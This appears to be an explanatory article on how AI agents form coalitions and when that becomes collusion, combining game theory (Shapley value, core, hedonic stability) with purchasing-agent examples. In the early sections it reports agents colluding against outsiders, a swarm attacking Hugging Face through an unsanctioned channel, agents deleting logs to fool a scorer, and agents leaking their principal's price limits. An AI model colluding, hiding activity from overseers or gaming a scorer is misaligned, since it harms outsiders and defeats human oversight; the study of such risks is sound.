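# Coalition formation among AI agents and the risk of collusion

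## What a coalition of AI agents is and when it is collusion

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions. Most current agents consist of a large language model, software that lets the model use tools and keep notes, and a way to send messages to other agents. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues. When several agents work in one setting, some may form a coalition, which is a group that coordinates its actions for joint advantage. The term comes from the branch of game theory that studies how groups form and divide what they gain. A coalition can raise the total that everyone receives, or it can take from people outside it. Economists and lawyers call the harmful kind collusion, and their standard example is price-fixing by rival firms. AI safety researchers now disagree about what the word should mean for software.

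Firms already delegate some of their purchasing to AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, reports that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within fixed limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but using agents on both sides would be only a small step.

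### Three buyers and one supplier

Suppose firms A, B and C each use a purchasing agent to buy the same part from one supplier. Each firm needs 800 units. The supplier charges €10 a unit, or €9 on any order of 1,500 or more. The agents of A and B get in touch and place a single order for 1,600 units, which saves each firm €800.

These two agents form a coalition. It is also a side group because it leaves out the third agent; the grand coalition would include all three. Firm C, its agent and the supplier are outsiders because they have no part in the deal but may be affected by it. The supplier delivers to only one address, so firm A spends €500 storing and forwarding B's half. This leaves A with €300 of its €800 saving, while B keeps its full €800. If B transfers €250 to A, each ends up with €550. Game theorists call a transfer that settles how partners divide a joint gain a side payment.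 If the two agents arrange all this in a message thread that C's agent and the supplier cannot read, they are using a private channel.

Cooperation among AI agents is collusion when it meets two conditions. First, it must leave someone outside the coalition worse off or make the system fail at its purpose. Second, it must go against the rules or the intent of the people who set the system up.

The pooled order meets neither condition. The supplier offered the discount to anyone who bought enough, firm C pays what it paid before, and buyers are allowed to combine orders. Crowell & Moring's *Getting Ready For a Group Discount* explains that joint purchasing can help smaller companies stay competitive and can lower prices for consumers.

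Suppose the same two agents instead order separately, after agreeing that neither will offer more than €8. If the supplier has to clear its stock and would otherwise have sold them 1,600 units at €10, it loses €3,200. This is a buyer cartel, and EU law does not distinguish between buyer and seller cartels, according to a European Commission paper for the OECD. The two cases can look much alike from outside. According to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*, members of a buyer cartel coordinate their conduct without negotiating jointly with the supplier. Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance* reports that British guidance considers, among other things, whether suppliers knew of the joint purchasing.

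A coalition can also meet one test without meeting the other. If the supplier has only 2,000 units, the pooled order leaves firm C with 400, half of what it needs. C is harmed, but A and B broke no rule. Or suppose that both firms forbid their agents to use unlogged channels, and the agents swap delivery dates through an unlogged shared file. The agents broke a rule but harmed no one. Firm A has a reason to tighten its controls, but this is not collusion.

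Whether a coalition counts as collusion depends on whose rules apply, since firms A and B may welcome the €8 ceiling. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most of the failures they catalogue, typically benefits the organisation that deployed the agent and harms consumers and the market. In a market, the test is therefore whether the coalition breaks the law or the marketplace's terms, not whether the principals consent to it. Inside a company that owns all the agents, the test is what the company intends.

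Some writers count coordination as collusion only if it is secret. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues against requiring secrecy, using the example of a swarm of OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board while attacking the company Hugging Face in July 2026. People readily described the episode as collusion, even though investigators found that the agents rarely tried to hide from humans. A commenter objects that agents that tried to delete logs of their activity clearly wanted to conceal it; the post replies that they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than humans. Secrecy is also not enough to make coordination collusion, since friends can secretly plan a surprise party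 without colluding. It is better to treat secrecy as evidence of collusion, and often good evidence, than as a requirement.

### Two definitions and where they part

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) formally defines collusion in a way that needs no judge. It uses a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act over many rounds, each player sees only part of the situation, and the players' actions and chance together determine what happens next. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition. On this account, the usual notion of collusion has three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the last, because the harm is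 the same whether or not the agents act in secret, and because it is doubtful that software has intentions.

Write π for the strategies that all players follow at the outset, π′ for an alternative set, and U_i(π) for what player i receives under π. Choose at least two colluders and at least one victim, with no player in both roles. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and
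- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The €8 ceiling is weakly collusive relative to separate bidding. In a single round it may not be strongly collusive, because A's agent could offer €8.10 and take stock that B wanted. If the agents meet every week and a breach ends the arrangement, breaking it may benefit neither of them.

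Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation in a setting where people did not want it. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes from this taxonomy that shared protocols and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives and call for other remedies. This argument assumes that agents maximise some utility, which Rose and colleagues doubt is true of language models.

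The two definitions give different answers in at least two kinds of case. When the pooled order leaves firm C short, A and B gain and C loses, so the order is weakly collusive under Foxabbott and colleagues' formula. Hammond and colleagues would have no reason to call it collusion, because nobody designed the market to keep A and B apart. In the forum post's example, an untrusted AI agent tries to break into a data centre, a monitoring program reports it, and humans shut it down. If payoffs reflect success at each party's goal, the monitor and the humans have gained at the agent's expense, so the formula classifies them as the colluders. Conversely, Hammond and colleagues' definition includes agents whose interests fully agree and which cooperate on something that people do not want. If no player in the game loses, the formula does not classify this cooperation as collusion.

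Rose and colleagues argue this last point using the Hugging Face attack, which left no agent worse off but harmed Hugging Face, a company outside the group. A modeller could repair the formula by adding Hugging Face as a player, but would then have to decide what counts as its loss, which again requires judgment. Their objection that the formula reintroduces intention through utility is weaker, at least for purchasing agents, because an analyst can use the firms' money as the payoff without attributing wishes to the software.

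The forum post concludes that no neutral definition exists, because the same cooperation is welcome to one party and collusive to another. That seems right. The two tests keep the comparison of gains and losses from Foxabbott and colleagues, and the condition that the cooperation is unwanted from Hammond and colleagues. They also require anyone who alleges collusion to name whose rules or intent the agents defeated.

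### Patterns that resemble a coalition

Agents can act alike without having formed a coalition. To help distinguish the two cases, Rose and colleagues propose the condition that removing the communication between agents in a coalition should end the harmful action. They drop this condition from their working definition because a monitor usually cannot rerun events without the messages, but whether it holds is still the right question to ask about a case.

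Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they reach the same outcome without any message or agreement. Suppose the agents of A and B never communicate, but each sees the other's bids. Each learns that raising its bid this week leads the other to bid higher next week, so both stop raising. The supplier receives the low price that a cartel would have paid. Economists have studied this pattern at length in pricing programs. Closing private channels would not prevent it, because the agents use none, but hiding the bids might. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents whose communication is unlike human communication. A bid of €7.93 can be an offer, a signal, or both. Rose and colleagues go further and count observing another agent's past actions as communication, which makes much tacit collusion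 explicit.

Mere conformity lacks the joint advantage that collusion requires. C's agent may accept payment within 30 days because the others do, although its firm would do better with 60. Reid and colleagues attribute this tendency to training that makes language models agreeable, so that in a group they move towards an apparent consensus without checking it. Conformity can help a coalition recruit, but an agent does not join a scheme just by following the others against its principal's interests.

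Copies of the same model may make the same choice without coordinating. If all three firms use the same model, and that model usually opens at €8.50, the supplier receives three identical bids and suspects a cartel. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can correlate two decisions, as communication can. Here the common cause is the shared model, and the bids would stay identical even if someone cut every link between the agents. Replacing one agent's model with a different one would be a better check than cutting the links.

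A harder case arises when an agent reasons from the fact that the other agent is its copy. Suppose two agents each choose once between holding their bid down and outbidding the other. If both hold, each receives 3. If both outbid, each receives 1. If only one outbids, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. An agent that believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p expects 3p from holding and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, from outbidding. Holding is therefore better whenever p exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality, and to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates about the world. The standard objection is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and outbidding yields more whatever the other does. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. The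 supplier need only care whether the models reason this way, because if they do, two agents could keep the price low together even if the supplier closed every channel between them and hid all past bids.

### How AI agents differ from the players of classical theory

Textbook game theory assumes that players are separate individuals with settled preferences. The first assumption fits AI agents less well because they can be copies of each other. Developers can run millions of instances of one trained model, as Hammond and colleagues observe, so an agent may meet partners whose dispositions match its own far more closely than any human colleague's would.

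Agents can also message one another with very little effort. An agent can approach every other agent in a system within minutes, whereas human conspirators spend time and take risks to find one another. An overseer who does not know which group to watch has to consider every possible group. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 4 for the three purchasing agents, 1,013 for ten agents, and over a million for twenty.

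Agreements between parties who deal with each other repeatedly usually hold because each side remembers a breach and expects to meet the other again. An operator can erase an agent's notes or start a new instance, which may end a coalition but may also let an agent that cheated escape its record. Reid and colleagues make the related point that reputation systems need persistent identities, because an agent could otherwise return under a new one.

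The gain from a coalition may go to the agents' principals rather than to the agents themselves. In the purchasing case, firm A receives the €250 and its agent owns nothing. A human buyer who joins a cartel risks dismissal or prosecution, but Reid and colleagues write that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards, and has no information about those standards unless someone supplies it. They add that developers typically train language models to serve one user at a time, and that the models do not reliably keep the information of several parties apart. A's agent might therefore tell B's agent the highest price that firm A would pay, just because B's agent asked. The agent's loyalty to its partner would then cost its own principal, firm A, money.

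Promises between agents are not always binding. An agent can send the message "I will not bid above €8" and then break its word without penalty; game theorists call such messages cheap talk. An agent might instead make its promise binding by lodging a deposit in a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically when coded conditions hold. When agents abandon a collusive plan that nothing enforces, they do not always do so for gain. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an auditing framework for groups of language-model agents, describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in text to collude but then often choose actions that are not collusive.

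### What theory, experiment and observation can establish

Theory can show which coalitions would be stable, given the payoffs and possible moves. Its results are certain if the assumptions hold, and they cover cases nobody has tested. But they cannot establish whether a particular language model behaves like the player in the proof.

Showing what causes collusion requires experiments. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, open a private channel between two agents, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and compare the results. A difference across enough runs is evidence that the channel caused it. Because the experimenter also wrote the task and its scoring rule, they can measure harm exactly, as the shortfall from what the group achieves under normal operation. But the setting is artificial, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If the instructions told the agents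 to collude, the result shows that they can, but not how often they would do so unasked.

Observing agents at work, or prices in a real market, avoids the artificial tasks of experiments but usually provides no comparison case. Investigators can read an incident's logs to establish who wrote what to whom, but they can rarely rerun the incident without the messages to see whether the outcome changes. The known incidents also do not show how often agents form side groups, because people investigate the cases that caused trouble and seldom count the times when agents could have formed one and did not.

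## Theory: how coalitions divide their gains and when they hold

In the purchasing example, firms A and B used a side payment to split their net saving equally. They could have agreed on a different split, and C's agent could have tried to lure A away with a better offer. Cooperative game theory studies the possible outcomes of such bargaining. It starts from what each possible group could earn by itself and leaves out the messages and offers.

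### What each group can earn

N is the set of all n agents, and S is any coalition among them. The characteristic function v assigns to each S the total v(S) that its members can secure together, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, requires v(S) to be an amount the coalition can guarantee itself, whatever the other players do.

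Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a team of three warehouse agents with these values:

- v({1}) = 10, v({2}) = 10, v({3}) = 4
- v({1,2}) = 26, v({1,3}) = 16, v({2,3}) = 16
- v({1,2,3}) = 36

Agents 1 and 2 earn 6 more as a pair than they do separately. Agent 3 earns 4 alone but adds 10 to the pair's earnings when it joins them. The total is therefore highest when all three work together, and they have 36 to divide.

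### Paying each agent its average contribution

The Shapley value gives each agent what it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order of joining. The average is needed because what an agent adds depends on who has already joined. Agent 3, for example, adds 4 if it joins first and 10 if it joins last.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
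| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | 14.67 | 14.67 | 6.67 |

In the second row, for example, agent 1 brings 10, agent 3 raises the total to 16, and agent 2 raises it to 36. For any number of agents, the payment to agent i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

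The case for this rule is that no other rule has all four of the following properties. It distributes the whole total, gives equal amounts to interchangeable agents, and gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything. If the agents do two separate tasks, the amount each agent receives for both is the sum of what it receives for each.

### Divisions that no group would leave

None of those properties guarantees that the agents will accept the result. If some of them could earn more by leaving together, they have a reason to go. The core is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason. Writing x_i for the payment to agent i,

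core(v) = { x : Σ_{i∈N} x_i = v(N), and Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) for every coalition S }.

The Shapley value passes this test in the warehouse. Each agent gets more than it earns alone. Agents 1 and 2 together get 29.33, more than the 26 they could earn as a pair. Agent 3 and either of the others together get 21.33, more than the 16 they could earn as a pair.

An equal split of 12 each is unstable because agents 1 and 2 would get 24 between them but could leave and earn 26. They will stay only if they get at least 26, which leaves at most 36 − 26 = 10 for agent 3. The possibility of a side group therefore limits the outsider's share even if the group never forms. If the pair did leave, they would earn 26 and agent 3 only 4, so the total would fall from 36 to 30. Just threatening to leave can move 2 units from agent 3 to the pair without reducing the total.

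The agents still have plenty to bargain over, since agent 3 can receive anything from 4 to 10 inside the core. The six rows of the table above are the corners of this core, and the Shapley value is their average. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that this holds in every convex game, meaning a game in which an agent never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Agent 1, for instance, adds 10 alone, 12 to agent 3, 16 to agent 2 and 20 to both. In convex games, dividing the gains by the Shapley value can therefore both reward contribution and keep the team together.

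### When every division can be overturned

Now suppose that any two of three agents can secure a prize of 1, that the third adds nothing, and that one agent alone gets nothing. Garrido-Merchán describes this as majority voting. A stable division would have to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. But the three payments sum to 1, so the left side is 2, and the core is therefore empty.

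The same result follows without algebra. In any split, at least one agent gets something, so the other two have less than 1 between them and can both gain by joining up to take the whole prize. If agents 1 and 2 agree on half each, agent 3 can offer agent 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Agent 1, left with nothing, can then offer agent 3 half, and the cycle never ends. The Shapley value gives each agent a third, but any two of them could both get more by splitting the prize between themselves.

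Bargaining that never settles partly protects against collusion, because no pair is secure, but it also gives every agent a constant incentive to form a side group. If agents do settle on a division, something outside the characteristic function must have stopped the bargaining, such as a deadline, a rule or a binding contract.

### A test for whether a stable division exists

Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 found the exact condition for a non-empty core. Suppose each agent has one day, which it may spend in a single coalition or divide among several. A coalition S works only while all its members are present, and it earns v(S) for a full day and half of that for half a day. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable of this kind earns more than the grand coalition does by working all day. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) explains the condition in much the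 same way.

In symbols, let λ_S ≥ 0 be the fraction of the day for which coalition S works. A timetable is valid if every agent's time adds up to one day:

Σ_{S∋i} λ_S = 1 for every agent i.

The core is non-empty if and only if every valid timetable satisfies

Σ_S λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N).

Game theorists call a game that meets this condition balanced. To see why a game with a nonempty core must be balanced, suppose a division x is in the core, so that v(S) is at most the sum of x_i over S for every coalition S. If we multiply each of these inequalities by λ_S and add them up, each x_i appears with total weight 1, so the right side is the sum of all the payments, which is v(N). The weighted sum of the v(S) is therefore at most v(N). The proof that every balanced game has a nonempty core uses the duality theorem of linear programming.

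*On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) points out that the simplest timetable is a partition, in which each agent spends the whole day in one group. But checking only partitions can't establish that the core is non-empty. In the majority game, no partition earns more than 1. If each pair works for half a day, however, every agent is busy for exactly one day and the total is 3 × ½ = 1.5. The core is empty because this total exceeds the 1 that the grand coalition can earn. If the grand coalition could earn 1.5, paying each agent ½ would be stable.

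For three agents, only five timetables need to be checked besides the grand coalition. In the warehouse, three agents working alone earn a total of 24. A pair and a single agent earn 30 if the pair is agents 1 and 2, and 26 otherwise. The three possible pairs, each working half a day, earn 29 in total. All five totals are below the 36 that the grand coalition earns.

Stability is much harder to check in larger groups. The core places one constraint on each non-empty coalition, so the number of constraints roughly doubles with every agent added. Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, review results showing that the problem is computationally hard for most classes of game, so no known method stays fast as the number of agents grows. Their method finds some corners of the core and accepts any division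 between them. It never accepts an unstable division but may reject a stable one, and it assumes the characteristic function is known. In practice, an unstable division may last because no agent finds the group that could profitably leave. Software agents that can test many groups quickly may find such a group sooner than people would.

### Contribution against bargaining power

The Shapley value and the core can give very different divisions of the same gains. Suppose agent 3 can produce a value of 1 with agent 1, agent 2, or both. No agent produces anything alone, and agents 1 and 2 produce nothing together. Garrido-Merchán presents this as a market for gloves, in which agents 1 and 2 each hold a left glove, agent 3 holds a right glove, and only a matched pair has value.

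Agent 1 adds something only if it arrives after agent 3 and before agent 2. That happens in one of the six orders, so agent 1's Shapley value is 1/6. Agent 2 also gets 1/6, and agent 3 gets the remaining 2/3.

Agents 1 and 3 then have 5/6 between them, although they could earn 1 without agent 2. Stability requires x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Since the three payments sum to 1, the first inequality leaves nothing for agent 2 and the second leaves nothing for agent 1, so the core contains only the division (0, 0, 1). This corresponds to a bidding war between agents 1 and 2. If agent 1 offers to work for 1/6, agent 2 can offer to work for less, and the undercutting stops only when both offer to work for nothing.

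Garrido-Merchán treats the two as answers to different questions, one about what an agent contributes on average and the other about what it can insist on. That reading is reasonable, but it does not tell an observer which division to expect. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller groups within it have other options. An analyst who wants to measure how far a side group has moved the division must therefore choose a baseline, and the choice matters here because the baseline gives agent 3 either 2/3 or everything.

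### Two agents that bargain as one

Agents 1 and 2 can end the bidding war by agreeing to negotiate as a single party. Agent 3 then has only one possible partner, and neither side can produce anything without the other, so an equal split gives 1/2 to agent 3 and 1/4 each to agents 1 and 2. Compared with the Shapley value, agents 1 and 2 each gain 1/12 and agent 3 loses 1/6. Compared with the core, they each gain 1/4 and agent 3 loses 1/2.

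The three agents' total is 1 before and after agents 1 and 2 make their agreement, so an operator who tracked only the team's output would notice no change. But the third agent is worse off, and if the rules required agents 1 and 2 to compete, their agreement is collusion.

The equal split depends on the bargaining procedure. Garrido-Merchán works through a standard model in which two sides take turns making offers and each rejection multiplies the prize by a factor δ, which is less than 1. The side that moves first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the prize, which is two thirds when δ = 0.5 and 50.25% when δ = 0.99. AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so delay should usually shrink the prize very little and the split should be close to equal, unless the software limits the number of rounds.

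Other side groups reduce the total. Shapley describes a glove market with one more trader on one side than on the other, where two traders on the longer side might withdraw to raise the price. Suppose four traders hold right gloves, three hold left gloves, and a pair sells for $1. By Shapley's figures, the four get about $0.27 each, or $1.09 together. If two of them withdraw, the remaining two get $0.65 each, or $1.30 together, which is enough to compensate the two who withdrew. The market now makes two pairs instead of three, so the traders as a whole lose $1, and the combined share of those holding left gloves falls from $1.91 to $0.70. Shapley calls this a common way of supporting prices where collusion is possible.

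### When joining forces backfires

Agents can also lose by bargaining as one. Suppose a job worth 1 requires all three agents. By symmetry each gets 1/3, so agents 1 and 2 together get 2/3. If they merge, there are two parties, each with a veto, and an equal split gives the pair only 1/2. The game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. Chae and Heidhues's explanation, as reported in Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (2005), is that the merger replaces two rights to talk with one, which benefits the outsider.

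*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a condition that covers both cases. It depends on the two colluders' complementarity, which is how much more they add together than separately. Merging helps the pair if the presence of other players reduces this complementarity and hurts it if their presence increases it. For agents 1 and 2, the complementarity is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) without agent 3, and v({1,2,3}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({3}) with it. If d is the second amount minus the first, merging changes the pair's combined Shapley value by −d/6 in a three-agent game.

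| Game | d | Agents 1 and 2 separately | Agents 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 needs either 1 or 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Any two can take the prize | −2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The job requires all three | +1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Warehouse | +2 | 29.33 | 29 |

Substitutes therefore gain by merging, because they stop undercutting each other, but two agents lose by merging when a third agent makes them more valuable to each other. Warehouse agents 1 and 2 are in the second group. They can limit agent 3 to 10 by threatening to leave, but they would lose a third of a unit by negotiating as one.

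The sign of d can depend on how well the agents know each other's information. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two agents earn 1 each alone and 2.5 as a pair if all information is open. Merging then raises each agent's share from about 1.22 to 1.25. If each holds private information that it has no incentive to report truthfully, the pair can earn only 2, and merging lowers each share from about 1.135 to 1.125. Agents that can inspect each other's records may therefore gain from forming a side group that would not benefit agents that cannot.

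The result also depends on how the bargaining protocol treats a merged pair. In Vidal-Puga's mechanism, each group first settles on a proposal, a random draw selects one group's proposal, and the other groups accept or reject it. The paradox appears if every group has the same chance of being drawn, but if the chance is proportional to group size, the merged pair keeps its 2/3 when the job requires all three agents. Vidal-Puga (2012), a later version of the paper, shows that this change removes the paradox in all convex games. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α. A merged pair therefore has the power of one agent when α is 0 and of two when α is 1.

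This gives whoever designs a marketplace for agents some control over which side groups are profitable. Counting a merged pair as one bidder discourages mergers between agents that a job needs jointly, but not between substitutes, which gain from merging even when counted as one. Giving the pair the weight of two bidders leaves the outsider with less. If agent 3 needs either 1 or 2, the merged pair would then take 2/3 of the gains rather than 1/2.

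### Assumptions that AI agents strain

These results assume binding agreements. In the merged pair, each member gets 1/4. Agent 3 can offer agent 1 alone 0.4 and keep 0.6, so both do better than under the merger. If agent 1 has only promised in a message to stay with agent 2, nothing stops it from accepting. Agent 2 can then undercut agent 1, and the bidding war resumes. A smart contract or the prospect of future dealings could hold the pair together. If nothing does, the theory overstates how much agents gain from such side groups.

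They also assume transferable payoffs. Shapley requires players to measure their gains on a common scale and to transfer them freely, as money allows. A purchasing agent may be authorized to place orders but not to pay another firm. Suppose an operator credits each of three warehouse agents with 12, while agents 1 and 2 could leave and receive 13 each. If agent 3 can pay each of them slightly more than 1, all three stay and agent 3 keeps nearly 10. If it cannot, the pair leaves and the total drops from 36 to 30. Here a ban on side payments, which an operator might impose to prevent collusion, would break up a useful team. Agents that cannot make side payments can still choose which group to join, but predicting their choices requires a different model.

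Each agent must also know what every group could earn, including groups that have never formed. Formal models usually allow agents some private information but assume that they start from the same beliefs. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, argue that agents in most real settings don't share these starting beliefs. They also cite experiments with people to question the assumption that agents pursue only their own payoff. Language models trained to be agreeable may also violate this assumption. For example, agent 3 in the warehouse might accept a payoff of 3 because the others seem to expect it, even though it would earn more by working alone.

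A single number for each coalition also leaves out some strategic detail. If agent 3 could sabotage the other two only by badly harming itself, the amount they could guarantee themselves would fall below 26, even though agent 3 would probably never do it. Shapley notes that v(S) then understates the coalition's prospects, and recommends a modified function due to Harsanyi. A coalition's earnings may also depend on how the outsiders group themselves, but v(S) depends only on who is in S.

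Finally, the theory takes the list of players as fixed, whereas a firm can run as many copies of its agent as it likes. A firm can therefore gain by splitting into several players, the reverse of the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose two firms must cooperate to earn 1 and would split it equally. If one firm divides its part of the job between two essential agents, and the other firm treats them as separate parties, an equal split among the three raises the first firm's share from 1/2 to 2/3. This advantage need not persist in large groups. In a model of small landowners who pool land and labour, Shapley reports that splitting players who are already small hardly changes their combined value.

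## Theory: how agents sort themselves into groups

When agents cannot pay each other, game theorists model their choice of partners as a hedonic game. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, and its ranking depends only on who is in each group, not on how the remaining agents arrange themselves. The outcome is a partition of the agents into separate groups.

Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, introduced the idea of hedonic coalitions for people who care about both what they consume and which group they are in. They found that groups may need to make transfers to each other, such as compensation for losing a member, to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, formalised tests of stability for agents that care only about which group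 they are in, and most later work builds on these tests.

### Three tests of stability

Suppose the purchasing agents of firms A, B and C can pool their orders but cannot pay each other. Two firms work well together, but adding a third makes deliveries harder to schedule. Firm C is small and gains the most from a joint order of all three.

| Group | A's agent gets | B's agent gets | C's agent gets |
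|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | – |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | – | 1 |
| B and C | – | 1 | 1 |
| Any agent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, set out the usual definitions:

- A partition is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather join another group or be alone, whether or not the other group wants it.
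- It is individually stable if no single agent can gain by moving without making a member of the group it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming a new group together.

The group of all three is Nash-stable, because any agent that left by itself would drop to 0. But it is not core-stable, because A's and B's agents would each get 3 instead of 2 if they left together. If they do leave, the new partition is core-stable, since neither A's nor B's agent can do better in any other group. It is not Nash-stable, because C's agent would gain by joining the pair. It is individually stable, because C's arrival would lower the other two agents' payoffs by 1 each.

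Every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable, but neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. In a real system, Nash stability is the right test if anyone can join a group, and individual stability is the right test if members can refuse newcomers. Core stability matters once agents can arrange to leave together. A's agent would leave the group of three only if it knew that B's agent was coming too, so a private channel between them could break up a partition that would otherwise last.

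Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result. The three agents get 7 in total when they all work together and 6 when C is left out. As in the warehouse, a side payment from C could have kept the team together.

A grouping can pass all three tests even when some agents would gain by moving together. Aziz and Brandl describe four agents in two pairs. No agent wants to move alone and no set of agents wants to form a new group, but one agent from each pair would gain if the two swapped places. A stricter condition, strong Nash stability, rules out such swaps.

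### A cycle with no stable partition

Sometimes no partition is core-stable. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 all prefer any pair to being alone, and being alone to a group of three. Their preferences over partners form a cycle:

- Agent 1 prefers agent 2 to agent 3.
- Agent 2 prefers agent 3 to agent 1.
- Agent 3 prefers agent 1 to agent 2.

Three agents have only five possible partitions, and each one fails.

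| Partition | Agents that would leave to form a new group |
|---|---|
| All three together | Any agent, to be alone |
| All three alone | Any two |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 3 and 1 |
| 3 and 1 together, 2 alone | 1 and 2 |

If agents 1 and 2 pair up, for example, agent 2 would rather be with agent 3, and agent 3 would rather be with agent 2 than alone, so those two pair up. Agent 3 prefers agent 1, who is now alone, so agent 3 leaves to join agent 1. Agent 1 then leaves for agent 2, restoring the original pair. The game has no Nash-stable or individually stable partition either, because each of these moves requires only one agent to join a lone agent that welcomes it.

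The majority game in the previous section cycled because an excluded agent could always offer someone a larger share. Here the agents have nothing to offer, and the cycle comes entirely from their preferences over partners. An operator could stop it by limiting how often agents may switch partners, but not by banning side payments.

Even two agents can fail to reach a Nash-stable partition if one wants company and the other wants to be alone. The first keeps joining the second, and the second keeps leaving. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, call this pattern run-and-chase. If agents can refuse newcomers, the second agent can keep the first out, so staying apart is individually stable.

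### When a stable partition exists

Cycles like the one above cannot arise if the members of each group always split its earnings equally. Agent 1's preference would then mean that the pair 1–2 earns more than the pair 1–3. Agent 2's preference would mean that 2–3 earns more than 1–2, and agent 3's would mean that 1–3 earns more than 2–3. These three claims cannot all be true.

More generally, equal splitting guarantees a core-stable partition. The members of the group with the highest earnings per head cannot earn more in any other group, so they have no reason to leave. The same reasoning applies to the best group the remaining agents can form, and so on until every agent is in a group. Equal splitting does not guarantee a Nash-stable partition, because a weak agent may want to join a strong one that would rather work alone.

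Another condition guarantees Nash stability. Suppose each agent assigns a number to every other agent and values a group at the sum of its members' numbers. Game theorists call such preferences additively separable. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that a Nash-stable partition always exists if the numbers are also symmetric, meaning that any two agents value each other equally. Suppose an agent gains g by moving to another group. By symmetry, the members of its new group gain the value it gets from them, and the members of its old group lose the value it gives up. The other agents' combined gain is therefore also g, and the total over all agents rises by 2g. Since every move raises the total and there are only finitely many partitions, the moves eventually stop.

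AI agents may well break this condition, since an agent with access to a valuable database may be worth much more to its partners than they are to it. Aziz and Brandl prove that a stable grouping exists under different assumptions. Each agent judges a group mainly by the best set of partners in it, and any partner an agent wants also wants that agent. These assumptions suit complementary specialists better than a group in which everyone wants to work with the strongest agent.

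### How hard it is to find one

The number of partitions grows very quickly with the number of agents. Six agents can be divided into groups in 203 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Checking whether one partition is Nash stable is much easier. With ten agents, it takes at most 90 comparisons, one for each move an agent could make. Checking core stability can require looking at all 1,023 groups that ten agents could form.

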